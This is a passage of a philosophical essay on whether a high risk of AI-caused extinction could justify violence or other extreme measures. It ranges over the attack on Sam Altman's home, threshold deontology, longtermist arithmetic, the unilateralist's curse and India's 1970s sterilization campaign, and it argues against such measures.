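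Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at Altman's house, and police arrested two people. IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* (2026) found no confirmed link between the two incidents, so the shooting is not evidence of violence over AI.

The suspect in the first attack had posted 34 messages on the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes one from December: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator replied that the group would ban him if he called for violence. After the attack, PauseAI said that violence against anyone contradicted everything it stood for, and that everyone deserved to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones". Stop AI said it did not condone "any violence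 whatsoever", according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*.

PauseAI condemns attacking Altman mainly on principle. If he has the same claim to safety as everyone else, attacking him is wrong even if it would slow AI down. The group also warned that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to be heard. This is a reason to keep peaceful protest open, but the condemnation does not depend on it.

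There are also strong practical reasons not to use force. Thousands of people know how to build advanced AI, and attacking one of them does not remove the knowledge, the chips or the competing companies. An attack also discredits people campaigning for a treaty and gives companies a reason to be more secretive, which makes their work harder to monitor.

Yudkowsky would accept bombing a data centre, which might kill the people inside, so he cannot reject private violence on the ground that all violence is wrong. He needs to distinguish public from private force. A government that enforces a treaty announces the rule beforehand and gives the other side a chance to comply, and courts or voters may hold it to account, whereas someone who sets out to kill executives has decided alone who should die. This distinction is sound, but it justifies state force only when the state acts under a public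 rule. A coalition enforcing a treaty meets that condition much more clearly than a state carrying out covert sabotage.

Some people who take the danger of AI seriously reject using force to stop its development. On the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a commenter objected to Yudkowsky's proposal that governments commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. The commenter saw the proposal as a reason to take more seriously warnings against "naive utilitarianism", in which people take extreme actions on the basis of a simple calculation.

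### Whether a high estimate of doom implies violence

Critics sometimes say that anyone who really believed AI was likely to kill everyone would resort to violence, so those who claim to believe this but condemn violence must be insincere or inconsistent. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* similarly wrote that Yudkowsky's proposals are deranged if the risk is about 1 per cent, but that if it is 50 per cent or more, "we all become Butlerian Jihadists". The phrase comes from the novel *Dune*, in which humans destroy their thinking machines. The man accused of attacking Altman's home reportedly used a version of it as his online name.

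A high probability of extinction justifies violence against AI development only if the violence would lower that probability and no moral constraint forbids it. Absolutists can reject the argument on the second condition alone. Consequentialists don't recognise such constraints, and for threshold deontologists, extinction would pass almost any threshold for overriding them. But both can deny that violence would help, and the practical reasons against it are just as good at a 90 per cent risk of extinction as at 1 per cent.

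Private judgement is also especially unreliable here. Of the many people who fear AI, the one who turns to violence is likely to be the one who most overestimates the good that violence would do, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A rule that allowed anyone to kill if they sincerely believed it would save the world would also allow fanatics with that belief to kill.

Few people draw the inference in practice. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (20 per cent) and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (between 10 and 25 per cent). Tens of thousands of people signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, yet violent incidents remain rare. But if the allegations about the April attack are true, fear of extinction led at least one person to attempt murder, so PauseAI's moderators were right to challenge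 hints of violence early.

### The lawful options in late 2026

An extreme measure is necessary only if no lawful measure would be enough. Several lawful measures are now in use, although none is close to a worldwide ban.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety work has not progressed enough. The company is moving more than 100 people to that work. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

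OpenAI responded the same day by proposing to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limit only as safeguards improve. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and lose human control, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service. It also said it had paused training of its strongest models in September and had lost ground to competitors as a result. Some staff want the companies to do much more. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

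These pauses are voluntary, and a company can end one at any time. Amodei therefore wants Congress to require outside testing, let regulators block dangerous models and slow down the use of AI to build its own successors. One of his proposals would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. A law would also remove the risk that competitors break cartel rules by agreeing to slow down. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News. OpenAI's own proposal does not specify the government's role or the consequences for a company that ignored the limit.

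The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Trump spoke against global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters before the meeting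 that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Someone who expects superintelligence within a year or two may conclude that all this is too slow. That would be a reason to press for longer pauses, binding laws and a real treaty, which governments could still adopt quickly if they became frightened enough, but it would not make an attack more likely to work. The agreement that Scher and colleagues want depends on cooperation between the United States and China, and if either bombed the other's data centres, the attack would probably destroy the best chance of reaching such an agreement.

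## How large the stakes must be to outweigh a prohibition

Attacks on AI companies are easy to condemn because they would probably achieve nothing, but a forbidden act that would make extinction slightly less likely is harder to judge. Threshold deontologists, who accept breaking a moral constraint when enough is at stake, have to say how much is enough and whether a tiny reduction in an enormous risk qualifies.

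### The appeal of a threshold

Suppose someone has hidden a nuclear device in a city, and the only way to find it is to torture an innocent person. Many people would find it absurd to forbid the torture if a million people would otherwise die, even if they would forbid it when only two lives were at stake. Threshold deontology, whose defenders include the legal philosopher Michael Moore, fits both reactions.

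Other believers in constraints were more hesitant. Robert Nozick called such cases "moral catastrophes" and left open whether constraints give way in them. Thomas Nagel thought people should keep to the prohibitions unless the case for breaking them was both overwhelming and extremely certain. Even then, he thought, they might have no innocent option.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other responses and treats them as evasions. Anscombe thought a truly moral person would not even consider the forbidden act. Bernard Williams thought these situations lie beyond morality, so that people simply act. One could also call the act wrong but praise the person who does it, which is close to Walzer's view of leaders with dirty hands. Or one could say that morality forbids the act but that a person has better reasons, all things considered, to do it, which lets consequences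 decide while denying that morality approves.

A threshold may be the same for every wrong, or it may rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that stepping on a snail takes much less to justify than stepping on a baby. A rising threshold suits extreme measures better, because breaking a treaty to deflect an asteroid should need less justification than bombing a city.

### Alexander's objection

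Larry Alexander, who wrote the encyclopedia's article with Moore, has argued that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If torture becomes permissible when it would save a thousand lives, why shouldn't the threshold be nine hundred or two thousand?

He also points out that a threshold has odd results in cases close to it. Suppose that a government may kill one innocent person only if this saves at least a million, and that a disaster threatens 999,999 people. The government may not kill anyone to save them. But if an official drags one more bystander into danger, the number reaches a million, the killing becomes permissible, and everyone except the victim survives. It is also unclear whether a government that may kill one person to save a million may kill a second to save just two more.

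The charge of arbitrariness is the easier objection to answer, because a threshold can be real even if its exact location is vague. Midnight is certainly night, even though nobody can name the minute when evening becomes night. Likewise, a threshold deontologist can be sure that two lives are too few and a billion are enough. In the case of the bystander, the deontologist can exclude people whom somebody endangered in order to reach the threshold. The deontologist can also require a separate justification for each victim, so that if killing one person must save a million, killing two must save two million.

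A new problem with that last reply is that a theory requiring a million lives saved for every person killed gives much the same verdicts as a consequentialism that counts a death one causes as a million times worse than a death one allows. The encyclopedia cites the economist Amartya Sen for the point that sliding-scale thresholds may be equivalent to this kind of consequentialism. The reasons would still differ, since a deontologist can say that the killer wronged the victim and owes something to the family. But if a ratio decides what is permissible, saving enough lives can justify any act.

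### What astronomical numbers do to a threshold

Suppose again that saving a million lives justifies killing one innocent person, and that lives saved in expectation count. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, and each lived for a century, the number of future lives would be

1,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 10¹⁶.

Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion would then save 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,000,000 lives in expectation, which reaches the threshold.

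Estimates of the number of future lives vary with the assumptions. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use 10¹⁴ for a civilization that stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. They also consider much larger futures, in which people settle other planets or conscious digital beings exist. According to Thornley's *Summary*, they think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴.

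| Lives counted | Reduction in extinction risk that saves a million in expectation |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 100 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10²⁴ | 1 in a billion billion |

The smaller reductions are cheap. In the 2019 version of their paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill assumed for illustration that a billion dollars of well-chosen grants would lower the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 1 in 100,000. At that rate, $10,000 would lower it by 1 in 10 billion. They were comparing charities and drew no conclusion about killing. But if there are 10¹⁶ lives to come, that $10,000 would save a million lives in expectation, and a threshold of a million would permit killing a stranger to raise that sum for AI safety.

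A higher threshold only increases the amount of money the killer must raise. If each victim's death had to save a billion lives, the killer would need $10 million.

### Counting fewer lives

The simplest way to stop this is to count only people who are already alive, since someone who never exists doesn't miss anything. The required reduction then rises to 1 in 8,000, which would cost $12.5 billion at the same rate.

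Greaves and MacAskill object that this way of thinking would also excuse governments from doing much about climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change which people are born. A more careful view might be that it matters how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, but that having fewer of them is not a loss. Someone who holds that view can condemn ruining the climate without counting 10¹⁶ future lives in the case against extinction.

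But even a 1 in 8,000 reduction in extinction risk is small. A reduction of a tenth of a percentage point would be eight times the threshold.

One can also accept that future people count but doubt that there will be so many. Greaves and MacAskill reply that pessimism has little effect on the expected number. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people should only halve the estimate. Optimism has a much larger effect, since even a 0.01 per cent chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected number.

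A better reason for doubt is that the danger may continue. If the chance of extinction stays at 10 per cent a century, humanity can expect about ten more centuries. At ten billion lives a century, that is only 100 billion lives, and a measure would have to cut the risk by 1 in 100,000 to save a million of them. Enormous estimates of future lives depend on the danger falling almost to nothing and staying there. But even a modest chance of that makes the expected number of lives enormous, so this reason for doubt holds only for someone nearly certain that it won't happen.

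### Requiring that the act be necessary and likely to work

The killer who wants $10,000 for AI safety could earn it, borrow it or ask for it. Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that even if the French Revolution helped to bring about liberal democracy, France could have become a democracy without the Reign of Terror. They think that when breaking a serious constraint would benefit the long-term future, some other option would almost always do about as much good.

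A threshold deontologist can therefore require that the act be necessary. They can also require that it be likely to succeed, as Nagel does with his condition of extreme certainty. This second requirement rules out killing for a 1 in 10 billion chance of making a difference, however many lives are at stake.

A defender of expected value will ask why saving a million people for certain should justify more than a one in ten chance of saving ten million does, since the expected number saved is the same. One answer is that a victim is owed a justification, and "your death will prevent a catastrophe" is a much better one than "your death will almost certainly achieve nothing". This gives the condition a basis in the idea of a constraint, which an arbitrary limit on the numbers would lack.

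A drawback of the condition is that it would forbid killing one person for a 1 per cent chance of saving everyone alive, which amounts to 80 million lives in expectation. The condition also has to apply to whole plans rather than to each step. A plan that will probably succeed may contain thousands of killings, each of which hardly changes the outcome, and one step that is sure to work does not justify a plan that will probably fail.

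### Limits on adding up harms

Another approach denies that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a great harm to one. In a case devised by Thomas Scanlon, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt a World Cup match. Many people think the staff should free him no matter how many viewers are watching.

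The principle does not directly protect an innocent person whose death would save others, because each of the others' deaths would be just as bad. In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) grants that limits on adding up different people's losses do not conflict with killing one person to save thousands. Such limits protect the victim only if we compare what each person stands to lose before anyone knows the outcome. In that comparison, the victim faces certain death, while a tiny reduction in extinction risk gives each other person almost nothing.

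An example from Johann Frick supports comparing people's chances in this way. A million children will die unless they all receive the same vaccine. One vaccine leaves every child with a 1 per cent risk of death. The other protects most children completely but is certain to kill 10,000 whom doctors can identify in advance. Either way, about 10,000 children die. Most people would choose the first vaccine, under which no child has to accept certain death for the sake of the others.

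However, if certain death always took priority over small chances, a government would have to treat one dying patient before vaccinating a population, even if the vaccine would save billions. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, finds that extremely implausible. Heikkinen also rejects it, and lets the larger group prevail when the difference in expected value is overwhelming. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the difference is almost always overwhelming, so the limit rarely holds in the cases where the threshold deontologist most needs it.

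Heikkinen also thinks it plausible that being brought into existence benefits a person, but less than being freed from extreme poverty does. If so, coming into existence matters much less to each future person than staying alive matters to the victim. Anyone who thinks that no number of moderate benefits can outweigh a death could then leave those future lives out of the sum, which brings the required reduction back to 1 in 8,000.

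### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill consider a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it requires such gambles whenever the payoff is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible reasons their case for longtermism might fail.

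Avoiding fanaticism is difficult too. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles that starts with a guaranteed benefit. At each step, the chance of winning falls very slightly and the prize becomes far larger. Someone who accepts every step ends up with almost no chance of winning anything, but anyone who stops must refuse a slightly less likely prize, no matter how much larger it is.

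Suppose a threshold deontologist ignores any probability below one in a million. The killing for $10,000 would then remain prohibited. But a measure that lowers the risk by exactly one in a million would save ten billion of the 10¹⁶ lives in expectation, which is 10,000 times the threshold. A tiny change in probability at the cut-off would therefore turn an absolute constraint into one with almost no weight. The cut-off also can't be much higher, because people sensibly guard against risks of about this size. Greaves and MacAskill note that cycling 35 miles carries a one in a million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet.

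### Accepting the result

A consequentialist can accept that saving enough future lives would justify killing, and add that in practice such killings would backfire or rest on worthless estimates. The first claim is a bigger problem for a threshold deontologist, whose threshold was supposed to keep constraints in force except in a catastrophe. If any act that slightly reduces extinction risk can meet the threshold, the constraint against killing no longer protects anyone, and only the practical reasons against killing remain.

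Greaves and MacAskill suggest keeping constraints absolute, or nearly so, for the most serious wrongs. This prevents any number of lives at stake from outweighing the constraint, but it might also forbid an act such as torture even if it were certain to save everyone.

### Absolutism and uncertainty

An absolutist can ignore these sums but still has to account for probability. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem, and deontologists have been trying to answer it since.

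Suppose the police may shoot a man who is about to release a deadly germ, but may never kill an innocent person. They are rarely sure whether a suspect is innocent. If the slightest chance of innocence forbids shooting, they can almost never shoot. The same standard would forbid many ordinary activities, such as driving and building roads, because they also carry some risk of killing innocent people.

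The absolutist might therefore allow the shot when the chance of innocence is below, say, 5 per cent. Now suppose there are two suspects in unrelated cases, each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The police may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.96² = 0.078, or nearly 8 per cent.

A plan to shoot both is therefore forbidden, although it consists of two permissible acts.

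One answer is that a constraint protects individuals, so the police should consider each suspect's chance of innocence separately and never combine the chances. This removes the contradiction but may permit too much. It would allow a policy that gave each of a billion innocent people a 4 per cent chance of being killed, which would kill 40 million on average. Nuclear deterrence spreads risk in a similar way, and the absolutists who condemn it usually base their objection on what governments intend, not on how likely each civilian is to die.

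### The two versions of the stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill wanted to show that people ought to do what is best for the far future, not merely that doing so would have the best results. Someone who believes in constraints can accept the second claim and reject the first. So can someone who believes in prerogatives, which are permissions to give extra weight to one's own life and projects.

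*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019) proposed a general principle that when the stakes are very high, constraints and prerogatives "tend to be outweighed", so one ought simply to do what is best. It argued that Kant was wrong to forbid lying even to save a friend's life, and that people in wartime Britain had to accept hardships and dangers that nobody could normally demand of them.

The examples don't support a literal reading of this principle, which would justify many extreme measures. Lying is minor compared with killing, and the wartime case concerns sacrifices people make themselves. A duty to risk one's own life for one's country does not imply permission to kill an innocent person.

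The 2021 version is much narrower. In it, Greaves and MacAskill say that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and there are "no serious side-constraints". They think this covers decisions about which charities to support or which career to pursue. In a footnote they ask whether their argument could justify atrocities, and answer that something close to absolutism is much more plausible for constraints as serious as those against atrocities.

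With this change, Greaves and MacAskill concede that the size of the future does not by itself show that anyone may break a serious constraint. A longtermist can no longer cite their argument to defend an extreme measure, because its main premise excludes such cases. Greaves and MacAskill have not shown that serious constraints always hold, either, and they leave that question to the debate about thresholds.

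### Mogensen, Heikkinen and Chappell

Andreas Mogensen argued against the 2019 principle. If "high stakes" means stakes high enough to outweigh constraints and prerogatives, the principle is true by definition but doesn't help anyone work out when it applies. If it means a great deal of value is at stake, the transmitter room is a counterexample, because with enough viewers the match would be more valuable than Jones's rescue, yet it would still be right to free him.

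Mogensen thinks a different difficulty is central, and illustrates it with the case of Hiroko, who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go somewhat less well, and agrees that it would be better to wait, but he doubts that she is required to. She is allowed to have a blind child rather than no child, and to have no child rather than a sighted one, so it would be surprising if she were forbidden to have the blind child rather than the sighted one. If Hiroko faced this choice repeatedly and conceived immediately each time, the total difference in value could grow without limit, and she would still have done nothing wrong.

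His explanation is that a reason can justify an act that would otherwise be wrong without requiring it. For example, saving a stranger at great risk to yourself justifies breaking a lunch appointment, but you don't have to take the risk. On the view Mogensen explores, the good lives that future people would have can justify what we do but never require it.

This would free people from a duty to serve the far future, but it gives a potential victim less protection, because an extreme measure needs only a justification. If that justification grows stronger with the number of good lives, killing someone might be permissible for the sake of 10¹⁶ of them, even though nobody would be obliged to do it.

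Heikkinen was also responding to the 2019 version, but his objection applies to the later one too. In his example, Lisa has a million dollars to spend on medical treatment. She can save one life now or set up a foundation that will treat a million minor ailments over several centuries. Neither choice breaks a constraint, so the narrower principle still seems to favour the foundation if the ailments together count for more than one death. Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do better to argue openly for adding up small benefits than to claim that their view fits nearly every moral theory.

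Greaves and MacAskill answer that limits on adding up effects across people would excuse people from obvious duties. A single soldier or voter hardly changes any other person's prospects, but people sometimes ought to fight or vote. In response to a referee, they concede that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identifiable people.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends the 2021 principle against Charlotte Unruh, who thinks the duty to help others leaves people free to choose whom and how they help. He calls the principle extremely modest, since even an absolutist can accept it. In his example, someone with a finger on a button that would send a robot to rescue a drowning person declines to press it because the rescue wouldn't advance the cause of music. Chappell thinks this is plainly indecent. He adds that good people try to find out what is most worth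 doing, rather than doing only the minimum that duty requires.

His example is persuasive about help that requires no sacrifice. It doesn't answer Mogensen and Heikkinen, who can agree that one should press the button and still deny that tiny benefits to enough people outweigh a life. It also doesn't support the case for an extreme measure, because pressing the button breaks no constraint.

### The paralysis argument

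In "The Paralysis Argument" (2021), MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the size of the future also creates a problem for strict constraints. If you drive to a supermarket to buy milk, you slightly delay other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child later that day, and the delay will change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person will then be born, who will affect other people and have different descendants. Over the centuries, your trip will almost certainly lead to early deaths that would not otherwise have happened.

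The trip will also prevent deaths, probably about as many. But most people who believe in constraints think the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons to provide a similar benefit. Suppose the trip causes a thousand deaths and prevents a thousand, and each death you cause counts twice as much as one you prevent. The trip is then as bad as causing five hundred deaths and preventing none. If you stay at home and do nothing, other people will still die, but you will only have allowed their deaths. A strict ban on causing harm therefore seems to forbid nearly everything except keeping still.

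It would even seem to forbid preventing human extinction, because anyone who does so helps bring about every later murder and fatal accident.

Few people will accept this, and believers in constraints have several ways to avoid it. They can say that ordinary lives contain enough benefit to outweigh the harm, even when the harm counts double. They can say that the constraint covers only intended harm, as Anscombe's definition of murder does. Or they can deny that the driver causes the later deaths in the sense that matters. If you delay a bank robber in traffic and the robbery happens a few minutes later than planned, you are not responsible for it, because you didn't make it more likely. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that an arms trader does harm through other people's choices. But an arms trader, unlike someone buying milk, makes killings more likely.

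According to the last reply, we can disregard the deaths that follow from buying milk because the trip is as likely to prevent deaths as to cause them. A threshold deontologist who accepts this reply should still count the distant lives saved by preventing extinction if there is good evidence that a measure lowers the risk. But if nobody can tell whether an extreme measure would lower the risk or raise it, the distant lives on each side cancel out, leaving only the people it would certainly kill.

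## Misjudged threats and abused exceptions

People who propose extreme measures usually believe they can tell that the measures would reduce the risk of extinction. Many consequentialists would still advise them to obey moral prohibitions, because people who conclude that a forbidden act will save the world are usually wrong.

### The argument from error

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord warns against fanaticism and acting alone when trying to reduce existential risk. He writes that people feel entitled to do whatever it takes when the stakes are immense and others are slow to act. He thinks one person acting without integrity could discredit the whole cause.

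In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill gives two reasons for restraint. The first is that there is plausibly a constraint against doing harm. The second, which is the only one a consequentialist can accept, is that simple calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice.

Even fairly careful people could usually be wrong when they decide that a forbidden act is necessary. Suppose, using invented figures, that such an act looks tempting on 1,000 occasions but would prevent a catastrophe on only 10. People recognise 9 of those 10, but they also wrongly judge the act necessary on 5 per cent of the other 990 occasions, or about 50. They are then right in 9 of the 59 cases where they decide to act, or about 15 per cent.

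A consequentialist might think a 15 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe is enough, because if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that chance is worth 1.2 billion lives. So the argument against exceptions works only if mistakes are very harmful as well as common. They could be that harmful if the act were a war or a world police state. If each mistaken act had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, the 50 mistakes would cause ten catastrophes on average, one more than the correct decisions prevented. The argument is much weaker against breaking the test ban to deflect an asteroid, because a mistake there would probably do far less damage.

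The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* adds that breaking common moral rules can reduce trust in society and in the rule-breaker's own group. A sophisticated consequentialist counts these harms, which a naive one overlooks, and so breaks rules less often but still decides case by case.

Rule consequentialists go further. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a version on which a rule is a genuine moral principle if it belongs to a set whose general acceptance would have consequences at least as good as those of any other set. If a ban on killing civilians belongs to such a set, killing them is wrong even on the rare occasion when it would do more good than harm. Critics have long asked why anyone should obey a rule when they know that breaking it would be better. The rule consequentialist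 can answer that people who think they know this are usually mistaken, but this answer weakens as people's evidence improves.

### The unilateralist's curse

Errors become more dangerous when many people can act on their own. Suppose 20 people could each carry out a harmful act, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

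1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or about 64 per cent.

This is the unilateralist's curse. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone wants to serve the common good, and people are as likely to underestimate an act's value as to overestimate it. But the person with the most favourable estimate decides for everybody, whatever the group thinks on average. If the harm from the act is about as large as the typical error in estimating its value, four people are enough to raise the chance that someone acts to about half.

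One of their possible examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who they say prompted Britain's atomic bomb project by confiding in colleagues. He realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, but he told no one until war broke out and he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. He later left the Manhattan Project because he came to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

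The curse also applies in reverse, when any one member of a group can block a good act. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a mission to deflect an asteroid. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a necessary mission, the chance of a veto would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The curse is therefore a reason not to let one party decide alone, whether it wants to act or to prevent action.

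### Deferring to the group, and what it costs

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people act alone less often, by just enough to offset the curse. They can start by sharing their evidence. If that is impossible or doesn't settle the matter, each can ask whether the act would still look good assuming everyone else judged it less favourably. They can also defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote even if they still disagree, or imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and they agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar the following February.

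In the example of 20 people, requiring a majority would cut the chance of a mistaken act from 64 per cent to less than one in a billion. This holds only if their errors are independent. If all 20 rely on the same faulty report, a vote offers almost no protection.

The same calculation shows that majority rule can also block good acts. Suppose the act would be good, but each person has only a 5 per cent chance of recognising this. If everyone is free to act, there is a 64 per cent chance that someone will, but under majority rule the group will almost certainly do nothing.

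Daniel Ellsberg's case suggests that this cost is real. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported him. They concede that much of what people now call progress began with individuals whose contemporaries disapproved, although people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on this concession. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every agent, since those who allow for it can avoid it.

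These are good reasons not to treat conformity as an absolute rule, but Ellsberg is a poor model for extreme measures. He gave the public information and left the decision about the war to others, whereas someone who bombs a city or releases a pathogen makes the decision for everyone.

### Sterilization in India

India's government carried out an extreme measure in the 1970s, a sterilization campaign. In 1967 William and Paul Paddock had argued in *Famine 1975!* that India was beyond saving and that America should send its food elsewhere. The next year the American biologist Paul Ehrlich began his best-seller *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When an Indian minister suggested sterilizing every man with three or more children, Ehrlich thought the United States should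 have pressed India to do it and sent helicopters and surgical instruments. He conceded that this might be coercion, "but coercion in a good cause."

India had run its own family planning programme since the 1950s, but it also faced outside pressure. In the mid-1960s President Lyndon Johnson released American food aid in small amounts, partly to make India do more about farming and birth control. The World Bank later lent money for the population programme.

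In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, took up sterilization as a cause. States set high targets, and some withheld pay from teachers and other employees who did not bring in enough people. Officials denied licences, loans or housing to people who refused the operation, and in some places the police rounded men up.

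The next government appointed the Shah Commission to investigate. The commission counted about 2.6 million sterilizations in 1975–76 and 8.1 million in 1976–77, nearly twice that year's target. It also recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints about the sterilization of unmarried people. Some people wanted the operation or the payment that came with it, so nobody knows how many acted under compulsion. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited in November 1976 and praised the government's determination. Voters put Gandhi out of office four months later, and sterilizations fell below a million the following year.

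Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed many people in the 1970s, but far fewer than the hundreds of millions predicted. India's wheat harvest had roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s, before the emergency began, largely because of new varieties. India's population has more than doubled since 1975, and women there now have about two children on average, down from nearly six in the 1960s. Most of that decline came after the emergency ended.

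Sterilization on this scale also could not have prevented the famine that Ehrlich expected. If each of the roughly 11 million operations had prevented two births, India would eventually have had 22 million fewer people, about 3.5 per cent of its population at the time. Most of the prevented births would have come after the 1970s.

The campaign differs from an existential-risk case because the forecasters mostly predicted mass starvation, not extinction, and because Indian leaders also wanted slower population growth for economic reasons. But those leaders accepted certain and often irreversible harm to identifiable people for an uncertain benefit, as anyone who adopts an extreme measure may have to do. A single case chosen because it went badly can't show how often such forecasts fail, though the confident predictions of nuclear war in the 1940s also failed.

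Officials, foreign lenders and prominent scientists shared the belief behind India's campaign, so a vote among them would probably have approved strong measures. The principle of conformity protects people against one person's unusual error but not against an error the whole group shares.

### Response risk

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) uses "response risk" to mean the danger that an attempt to reduce a risk will itself do harm. Climate scientists already include such harm in their assessments, and Cremer and Kemp want existential risk researchers to do the same. They worry especially about emergency powers, because a government can justify stronger ones when people are more afraid, and extinction is among the most frightening threats.

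Cremer and Kemp call a government's habit of reaching for emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act, which supports much of the country's surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The nuclear threat led it to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for each disaster's severity. This correlation is weak evidence that the powers caused the deaths, since badly governed countries might both use more of them and handle disasters worse.

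Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which values the future mostly for the enormous number of happy, technologically enhanced beings it might contain. On this view, a peaceful, sustainable future without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp think this leads to a trap, because people who refuse to stop dangerous technologies may then need the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes to survive them. They would rather consider bans, and point out that a 1976 treaty against using the environment as a weapon seems to have curtailed research into weather modification.

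Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on policies for reducing existential risk, and they want ordinary citizens to approve the policies before governments adopt them. They also want a more diverse group of researchers. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes, and that voters are unlikely to accept a plan that might kill them.

India offers some support for this. The worst coercion took place while the government had suspended normal democracy, and voters ended it when they got the chance. But voters protect themselves better than they protect foreigners or minorities, and future generations have no vote. Assemblies also take time, a serious problem in Bostrom's scenario of a dangerous discovery that spreads within days. They are better suited to deciding in advance what a government may do in an emergency than to running its response.

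### Torres's charge

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, has argued since 2021 that longtermism could justify atrocities, because astronomical numbers of future lives seem to outweigh almost any crime. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, has raised a similar worry. Cremer and Kemp cite both and quote a 2013 paper in which Bostrom wrote that even the tiniest reduction of existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives.

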